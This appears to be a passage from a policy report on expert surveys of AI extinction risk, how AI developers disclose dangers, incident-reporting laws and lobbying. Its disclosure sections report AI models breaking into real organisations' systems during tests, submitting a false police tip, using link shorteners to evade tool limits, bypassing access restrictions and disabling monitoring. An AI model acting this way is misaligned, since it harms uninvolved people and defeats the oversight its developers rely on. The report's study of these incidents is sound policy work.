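| Human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The median estimate was 10% when the question specified loss of control and 5% when it covered extinction from AI by any route. Loss of control is only one such route, so it cannot be the more likely of the two. Researchers seem to have answered according to what the wording brought to mind, so there is no reason to treat the difference as meaningful. The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

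When similar questions were asked later, the answers depended heavily on who responded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% before it began, about three times the researchers' mean. The attendees had chosen to come to an event on the subject, and they answered a slightly different question by picking a range.

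*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models from 33 developers to the original question. Their median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. The models' agreement adds little evidence about the danger because their estimates are far from independent. Developers train them on much of the same text, which probably includes reports of the 2023 survey.

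Individual estimates are even less representative. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Other researchers say the chance is practically zero, so advocates and opponents can both find estimates that support their position.

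Newer surveys cover more beliefs and near-term forecasts. In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published answers from 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. About 70% opposed halting AGI research until scientists could fully control such systems. The same year the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying a panel of more than 300 experts, which makes it possible to track how their views change. On average, they gave about a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI could do years of research in days or weeks.

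Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 experts whether they agreed with common claims about AI risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10% responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract gives 78%), and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

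But 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least 20% of respondents agreed with both statements. These answers can be consistent, because someone can take a risk seriously and still think others exaggerate it. The overlap does show that a researcher commits to little by agreeing that colleagues should be "concerned".

### When nine in ten do not reply

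Field warns that experts interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. It is possible to work out how much that would matter. Suppose concerned researchers were k times as likely to reply as unconcerned ones. Then:

true odds of concern = observed odds ÷ k

Concerned respondents outnumbered unconcerned ones 77 to 23, or about 3.3 to 1. If concerned researchers were twice as likely to reply as unconcerned ones, the true share who are concerned would be 63%. They would lose their majority only if they were more than about 3.3 times as likely to reply. If unconcerned researchers were instead twice as likely to reply, perhaps because they wanted to correct an exaggeration, the true share would be 87%. The finding that a majority of researchers are concerned therefore holds even with a fairly large response bias.

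The finding that only a minority of researchers think the risks are overstated is less certain. If researchers who think so were half as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be 60% rather than 43%. An advocate can fairly tell a lawmaker that most AI researchers probably want their field to take catastrophic risk seriously, but not that most reject the claim that the risks are overstated.

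Answers about timing also go out of date quickly. In Field's survey, 42% of respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined AGI as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. About 18 months after the survey appeared, staff at the leading companies wrote in the pacing letter that their employers believed they could be close to automating AI research.

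### Why the experts disagree

Field found that respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that operators could always turn off a misbehaving system, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control. They expected it to develop drives for self-preservation and wanted developers to move more slowly.

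The clusters also differed in what their members had read. "Instrumental convergence" is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their main goal is. Only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The abstract's claim that only 21% had heard of it is therefore too low. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15% thought operators could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

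Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting its premises. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. People who are already worried also have more reason to learn the terms. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. They knew somewhat less about machine learning than other respondents, so a sceptic could equally blame their concern on ignorance of engineering.

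In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the points where opposing arguments about AI diverge. They used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with scientists and company heads. The models sorted each argument's premises into facts about the present, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgments. On existential risk, the researchers paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. The two arguments contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. The researchers then identified "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all their other disagreements.

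| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers used it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, two computer scientists at opposite ends of the debate, both consider human extinction unacceptable and largely agree on what AI can do now, but their predictions differ. LeCun expects abilities to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks many well-behaved AI systems could keep a bad one in check. Yampolskiy expects systems to modify themselves and thinks there would be no second chance after a failure.

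Podcast guests are not a sample of researchers, and the host's interest in technology may push arguments towards forecasts. Language models sorted the arguments, although two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. An earlier project reached a similar result by a different method, which makes this one more believable. That project brought opposing experts together for months. Koçak and colleagues note that those experts hardly converged, and that they too disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts.

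Some of the disagreement is about words. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or another existential catastrophe. An official who hears two very different probabilities of doom should first check that they refer to the same event, then ask each expert how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Evidence can narrow disagreement on both questions, but evidence about recovery might come only from an actual failure.

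### Counterparts of the IPCC

Two bodies now do for AI some of what the IPCC does for climate change:

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | Two UN bodies, 1988 | Summit of governments, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Authors | Hundreds of scientists | More than 100 experts, led by Bengio | 40 experts serving as individuals |
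| Role of governments | Approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers who comment on drafts | Appoint the members |
| Output | A full assessment every five to seven years | Roughly a report a year, with shorter updates | A summary report every year |

All three summarise existing research and avoid telling governments what to do. The International AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, systems that can do many kinds of task. The UN panel's remit is broader but excludes military uses.

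Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which is slow but makes the summaries hard for them to disown. The AI safety report leaves the final say over its text to its writers, so it can be published every year, which matters because evidence about AI dates so fast. But a government that dislikes the report can more easily ignore it. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition, and in February 2026 it voted against appointing the UN panel's members, who were approved by 117 votes to 2. Neither the report nor the panel therefore has the support of the government with the most influence over frontier developers.

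How an assessment body handles dissent matters more for AI than for climate change, because AI experts disagree most about the worst outcomes. The IPCC's 2007 assessment left faster ice flow out of its main projections of sea-level rise because the scientists involved could not agree on how fast ice sheets might slide into the sea. The text disclosed this, but readers who looked only at the numbers got a reassuring figure that excluded one of the most worrying possibilities. An AI assessment limited to what everyone accepted would cover fraud and deepfakes at length but include little about loss of control.

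Bengio and colleagues instead present the opposing views on loss of control side by side, which is more informative but does not give officials a verdict. The IPCC also rates its confidence in each main finding, based on the amount of evidence and the degree of agreement. A similar scale for AI would serve the same purpose as the separate ratings of evidence that Lohn suggests.

Critics can also say that Bengio, who signed both the 2023 statement and the call for a ban on superintelligence, is a campaigner and should not lead a neutral assessment. Defenders can reasonably reply that the writers are open about disagreement and that a range of countries nominated advisers, but a chair with no public position would have been harder to attack.

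### Whether hearing of agreement changes minds

Campaigners value consensus partly because they expect it to persuade people. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on climate change. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues showed some of their 10,527 participants a message that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. They report effects as d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations:

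| Outcome | Effect (d) |
| --- | --- |
| More accurate estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Belief in climate change, on several measures | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05, not statistically significant |
| Support for public action | No direct effect |

If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 means that about 68% of people who read the message gave a more accurate estimate than the average person who did not. With no effect the figure would be 50%, and for belief in climate change it was at most 54%. So people readily learned what scientists think, but their own beliefs barely changed, and the message had no direct effect on the policies they wanted. Adding that 88% of the scientists consider climate change a crisis made no further difference. A 2022 meta-analysis by van Stekelenburg and colleagues, which covered climate change, vaccines and genetically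 modified food, found a similar pattern, with effects of 0.55 on perceived agreement and 0.12 on belief.

The effects were larger among people who had underestimated the agreement or had not heard the message before. They might therefore be larger for AI, because few people know of any survey of AI researchers. But small changes in belief would not make AI much more important to voters, since those who think extinction is likely are hardly more inclined than others to rank AI among their top issues.

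In the closest test for AI, Field had experts each read one of four texts, including a summary of the risks by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, and a magazine article that did not mention catastrophe. Concern rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.10 between two groups requires about 1,600 people in each, so Field's test could easily have missed an effect as large as those in the climate studies.

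Opponents can also undermine a consensus message. In a 2017 experiment on 2,167 Americans, van der Linden and colleagues found that a message about climate scientists' agreement raised estimates of that agreement by about 20 percentage points. The gain vanished when participants also saw a misleading petition, supposedly from thousands of scientists who rejected the consensus. Warning people about such tactics beforehand preserved between a third and two-thirds of the gain. That defence would not work as well for AI, because many of the dissenters are real experts with serious arguments. A claim that AI researchers agree AI will probably cause extinction would be false, and opponents could refute it with the researchers' own survey answers. The claim that most researchers want their field to take catastrophic risk seriously is weaker but would be much harder to refute.

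## Getting candid disclosure from AI developers

Frontier developers hold much of the evidence that could narrow researchers' disagreements. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the three had detected the intrusion on its own. Without the disclosure, outsiders might never have learned of the intrusions.

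### What developers can disclose, and how

A risk estimate is the easiest thing for a company to disclose. In 2025 Amodei gave a 25% chance that AI would go really badly. Such a number shows that an executive is worried, but nobody can check it. Test results and incident reports are more useful because they describe events that outsiders can ask about.

A company can also reveal abilities of models it has not released, or admit that it lacks a plan. In July 2023 OpenAI wrote that "we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI". It promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on this. Ten months later the team's co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned and said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Without his public criticism, outsiders would have had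 only OpenAI's promise to judge by. OpenAI dissolved the team after he resigned.

Each channel for disclosure suits some of this information better than the rest:

| Channel | What it suits | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System card, published with a new model | Test results | Says little about models used only inside the company |
| Risk report | The company's argument that its models are safe enough | The company chooses which dangers to cover |
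| Legal filings | Risks that matter to investors, and documents that a court demands | Lawyers favour broad wording |
| Testimony | Answers to direct questions | Witnesses can answer narrowly |
| Private briefing to government | Dangerous capabilities | The public cannot check it |
| Outside tester | Incidents the tester sees | Testers depend on the company for access |
| Staff speaking in public | Dissent and personal estimates | Staff may have to leave out the evidence |
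| Whistleblowing | What the company hides | Legal protection is narrow |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers safety tests before release, attempts by the models to cheat on tasks, and, for the first time, a detailed assessment of whether the models were misaligned. A risk report also draws a conclusion about the level of risk. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) argues that the company's models did not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. The report does not cover catastrophes that people cause deliberately with AI. Critics can challenge such an argument step by step, which is hard to do with a list of test scores.

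What executives disclose depends greatly on their audience, as their testimony shows. At a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman responded by talking about jobs. When another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said he feared the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". Two weeks later, he signed the statement on extinction risk from AI.

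An outside tester can disclose an incident before the developer does. On August 4, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a report on a test of Claude Mythos 5 that had gone wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the test, in which the model was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic published its own analysis, alongside an independent one, 80 days after the institute's report.

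### When a warning is credible

A company's account of its own failure carries weight because people tend to believe statements that go against the speaker's interests. US federal courts normally exclude second-hand testimony, but they can admit a statement by an unavailable witness if it was so damaging to the witness's own interests that few people would have made it without believing it. Ordinary listeners reason in a similar way. *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, 1966) describes an old, small experiment in which people read arguments attributed to a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded readers when arguing for stronger courts, but not when arguing for weaker ones.

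Warnings about AI are harder to judge, because it is unclear whether they hurt the company that issues them. Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by sending it and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still be informative, but becomes less so as the interests of speaker and listener diverge.

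Suppose a company knows its model's risk, a number between 0 and 1, and an official knows only that every value is equally likely. The official wants the strictness of the rules to equal the risk, while the company wants rules that are 0.1 lighter. The official cannot trust an exact figure, because the company would understate it. The company can credibly say only that the risk is "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 0.7. If it says "low", the official sets strictness at 0.35, the midpoint between 0 and 0.7, and if it says "high", at 0.85. A company whose risk is exactly 0.7 wants 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to lie. A company whose risk is above 0.7 prefers to admit that the risk is high.

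In this example, the official learns a good deal from "high", which means a value between 0.7 and 1, but "low" could mean anything from 0 to 0.7. If the company instead gains from alarm and wants rules 0.1 stricter than the official does, the dividing line moves to 0.3, and "high" could mean anything from 0.3 to 1. If the company's preferred rules differ from the official's by 0.25 or more in either direction, the official learns nothing from what the company says. The official therefore needs to know whether the company wants stricter or looser rules, and by how much.

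Critics who accuse AI companies of "fear marketing" think the companies gain from alarm because it brings them publicity and leads to rules that burden smaller rivals. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing its full GPT-2 model because of possible misuse, and the delay brought the company wide publicity. When it released the model nine months later, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

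Defenders reply that some of these warnings predate the products. Altman wrote about the danger in 2015, before OpenAI had anything to sell. Few industries advertise by saying their products might kill everyone, and such warnings invite the regulation that many companies spend money to avoid. This is a good reply to the claim that the fear is invented, but the warnings may still have commercial motives, since a sincere belief can also be good for sales.

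It helps to separate claims about a model's abilities from admissions that its developer failed to control it. A company that says its model can find software flaws is partly advertising. It has less to gain from admitting that the model ignored restrictions, though even that admission can make the model sound impressively clever.

A costly action can also distinguish companies that are sincerely worried from those that only want attention. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed that an action can reveal hidden information if it costs some people more than others. Suppose delaying a model costs any company $100 million in sales, and being believed is worth $50 million. A company that only wants attention will not delay, because it would lose $50 million overall. A company that also expects the delay to save it $80 million in damages would gain $30 million by delaying. Either company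 could issue a warning for free, so a warning alone would not show which one is worried.

The example works only if the company would have to pay for the harm it causes. Without liability, the worried company saves nothing by waiting, so the public learns less from a delay. A delay can also have an ordinary cause, such as a bug or a shortage of chips.

Individuals can send costly signals too. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to promise not to criticise it. He refused, even though he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take them. His refusal was strong evidence that he meant what he said about the company, but much weaker evidence that he was right, because sincere people can be mistaken.

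### Anthropic's report on unintended actions

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes four kinds of action Claude took. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Anthropic said the known cases had minimal impact.

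Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released a year earlier, submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude had been making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying anything or entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The website marked the tip as spam, so homicide investigators never received it.

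The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. Claude sent the tip on July 18, but Anthropic did not find it until September 28, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police on October 7, nine days after finding it. The complaint is fair, but it is mostly about poor monitoring rather than concealment.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the three intrusions it disclosed in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models had done. The search had missed some transcripts with internet access, and among them was a fourth intrusion from January. Staff noticed the gap while preparing material for METR, so the prospect of outside review improved the company's own account. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.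 But Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the first stage of that search, so Anthropic was relying partly on its own model to find its models' misbehaviour.

The October report named none of the organisations involved. Anthropic said that some had asked not to be named and that details could expose weaknesses in their systems. Readers could check the Philadelphia case because the police gave their own account. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reported that account while Anthropic was still planning to publish. For the other cases, readers rely mainly on Anthropic's account, although the company had told the White House and each government agency concerned.

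The charge that AI developers publicize dangers to sell their products does not fit this case well, since few people would buy Claude because an old, small model had sent the police a false tip. Anthropic did gain some credit for honesty, though, and the police would probably have talked about the incident anyway once they knew. As a result of the report, Anthropic restricted some kinds of internet access during testing, and the White House directed AI firms to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Before the report, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* had described a new monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

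### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later, the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. The next day, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

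Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was the way he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was part of the job and that OpenAI had given no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI and, according to the letter, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

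Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts without seeing the messages and the policies. Both could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an investigator, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. The researchers did not choose to lose their jobs, so the loss does not make their account more credible in the way Kokotajlo's refusal did. It also gives them a reason to blame their employer. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety.

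Who is right matters less for the effect on other staff. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes a letter in which the three researchers said that talk about their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to work in ways that had been an integral part of the job. If staff do not know exactly what the researchers were fired for, cautious ones will avoid anything similar, including useful conversations with outside investigators. OpenAI could reduce that fear without publishing secrets by telling staff precisely what they may share with an investigator the company has invited, and who can approve sharing anything else.

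### The statement on cryptography

On December 5, 2026, two competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to publish and when. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

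Secrecy is easier to justify here than in most company statements, because details could help attackers. Security researchers commonly report a flaw to those who can fix it before telling the public, and they often set a deadline for publication. Anthropic and OpenAI announced no deadline. They said they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders cannot check this without the dates.

The statement advertises the power of the companies' models, so on its own, critics could call it fear marketing. But governments could examine the evidence. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms now in use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The agency had learned of the discovery from the United States rather than making it separately, but it is part of an intelligence service with its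 own cryptographers.

A remedy was also ready, because the US standards agency, NIST, had published its first standards for post-quantum cryptography in August 2024. Governments wanted these methods to defend against future quantum computers, but the methods also lack the weaknesses that the AI models found. On December 2 the US National Security Agency had called for a faster switch, and the two companies moved their deadlines from several years away to the first half of 2027. The warning therefore came with an instruction that network operators could follow. Officials could do much less about an equally credible warning that a model might escape control, because there is no standard for making such a model safe.

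### What holds candour back

A company that reports its failures can look worse than a rival that does not look for its own. Customers may leave, and investors may pay less for its shares. Investors could also want to hear bad news, since a hidden danger might cost them more later, but executives who are raising money have an immediate reason to delay disclosing it.

Disclosure can also help people sue. In September 2026 an AI safety group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in (ABC News, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026), which OpenAI had announced itself. On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).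 The evidence includes the company's own reports, one of which disclosed that agents inside OpenAI had been able to disable monitoring (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

Bonta's complaint concerns OpenAI's conduct and what the state calls deceptive promises, not the act of publishing. Lawyers at other companies may still conclude that writing less down is safer. Complete immunity would be no better, because a company could escape the consequences of recklessness by confessing to it. US aviation has had a compromise since the 1970s. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system within ten days can generally avoid a penalty for it, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

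Staff who speak out may lose more than their salaries. Much of their pay may be in shares, the field has few employers, and workers on an H-1B visa generally have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. Until May 2024, other staff who left OpenAI faced the same exit terms as Kokotajlo. After journalists published the terms, Altman apologised and OpenAI released former staff from them. Ordinary confidentiality terms remain, and some are necessary, for example to stop staff from publishing instructions for a cyberattack.

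Antitrust law creates a different problem, because it limits what competitors may agree on. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

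US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough to show an agreement, so the plaintiffs will need further evidence. Companies also have broad protection when they jointly ask the government to act, as the staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* did. A private deal among developers to delay their models would be much riskier.

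Antitrust law doesn't stop a company from publishing its own incidents or test results. Antitrust risk is therefore a poor excuse for withholding them, though it is a reasonable one for not promising rivals a joint pause. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could specify which safety information competitors may share without discussing prices, customers or release dates.

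### What the law requires

Compulsory reporting removes part of the competitive problem, since a company no longer loses out by reporting what its rivals hide. The main laws differ in what they cover and how quickly developers must act:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
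| Who must report | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of similar models with over $500 million in revenue | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
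| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

"Operations" here means the calculations a company uses to train a model. A voluntary EU code of practice gives companies more exact deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

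SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The public will learn less than the state does, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state's emergency office must publish an anonymised summary of those reports every year from 2027.

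California's SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it subverts controls outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The false tip in Philadelphia almost certainly meets neither condition, so Anthropic probably had no duty under SB 53 to report it. The Hugging Face break-in is a closer case, because the agents escaped a test environment but injured nobody.

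The deadlines would not have fixed the main problem in Philadelphia either, because they start when a company discovers an incident or determines that one has occurred. Anthropic's nine days would have met a 15-day limit and missed a 72-hour one, but neither limit would have shortened the 72 days before the company noticed the incident. A law would have to require adequate monitoring to shorten that delay.

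The penalties also differ greatly for a large company. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. Bonta's public nuisance suit against OpenAI could cost the company more than an SB 53 penalty, because he wants a judge to make it give up profits from the practices he is challenging. All of these are more enforceable than the accord that company heads signed at the White House in September 2026, which President Trump called "morally binding", according to ABC News.

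SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with power over the matter. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law does not list journalists or private evaluators such as METR as protected recipients, so it would not clearly have protected the conversations at issue in the OpenAI dismissals.

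The RAISE Act adds no whistleblower protection, but New York's general labour law protects workers who report serious dangers to public health or safety. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

No US federal law specifically protects people who report dangers from AI. Securities law protects people who report fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but a company can build a dangerous model without defrauding investors. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would forbid retaliation against staff and contractors who report AI dangers or violations, and stop employers from making them sign those rights away. Congress appears not to have passed it as of early December 2026.

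Congress also does not appear to have overridden the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order by itself cannot cancel a state law.

### Whether lobbying matches the warnings

Anyone can check a company's warnings against what it asked lawmakers to do about a particular bill. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. The following month, *TIME* published documents showing that OpenAI had urged EU officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans and outside audits, arguing that such rules should be federal and that the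 bill would slow innovation. In March 2025 it asked the White House to exempt AI companies from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government.

A company can consistently support federal licensing and oppose state rules, because 50 sets of rules could be costly and confusing. But no federal licensing law existed, so OpenAI's position would have left its models with fewer binding rules. OpenAI would have been more persuasive if it had backed a specific federal bill with comparable duties and penalties.

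Anthropic's record matches its warnings more closely, though not perfectly. In July 2024 it asked legislators to weaken SB 1047, partly by removing the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After they accepted many of its changes, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, noting that it would require much of what Anthropic and other developers already did.

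For that reason the endorsement was fairly weak evidence of what the company believes. A company that supports a duty it already meets has to change little, and the duty may burden its rivals more. Support for compulsory outside audits with the power to delay its own models would be much stronger evidence.

### Judging a disclosure

Five tests help to judge a disclosure. It should be specific, timely, checkable by outsiders, costly to the speaker and tied to a decision. Outside checking deserves the most weight, because it can make up for a speaker's bad motives, whereas cost shows only that the speaker is sincere. The three cases from late 2026 did well on different tests:

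| Test | What to ask | Anthropic's October report | The dismissed researchers' letter | The cryptography statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specific | Which system did what, and how often? | Quotes the false tip and names the model, but not the organisations | Describes the researchers' work, but outsiders cannot see the disputed messages | Names no algorithms or methods |
| Timely | How long after the discovery did those affected hear? | Police heard after 9 days, but discovery took 72 | Published a week after the first news report | Government heard first, but the dates are secret |
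| Checkable | Who outside can confirm it? | The police, for one case | Nobody without OpenAI's records | US and British agencies, but not the public |
| Costly | What did the speaker give up? | Some reputation, with little sales value in return | Possibly future work in the industry | A faster, expensive switch of their own systems, though the news also advertises their models |
| Tied to a decision | What should someone now do? | Limit models' internet access during tests | Keep OpenAI's promises to admit outside safety monitors | Move to post-quantum standards |

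## Briefing lawmakers

Few legislators have time to read system cards or incident reports, so what they know about AI risk depends largely on who briefs them. The fullest accounts of such briefings come from ControlAI, a non-profit that wants a global ban on superintelligence. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, written by the group's head of parliamentary work in Britain, covers the first meetings, from late 2024 to May 2025. A sequel, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, continues the account to February 2026. Both are a campaigner's own reports, and neither includes the lawmakers' side.

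### From invitation to request

García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians who had already shown an interest in AI. This was slow, so ControlAI began writing to others without an introduction, and more of them agreed to meet than expected. Those who didn't reply to the first one or two messages usually just had full inboxes, so García Martínez kept writing to them. He reports that nobody was angry and some were grateful. Each meeting ended with a request for the name of a colleague who might be interested.

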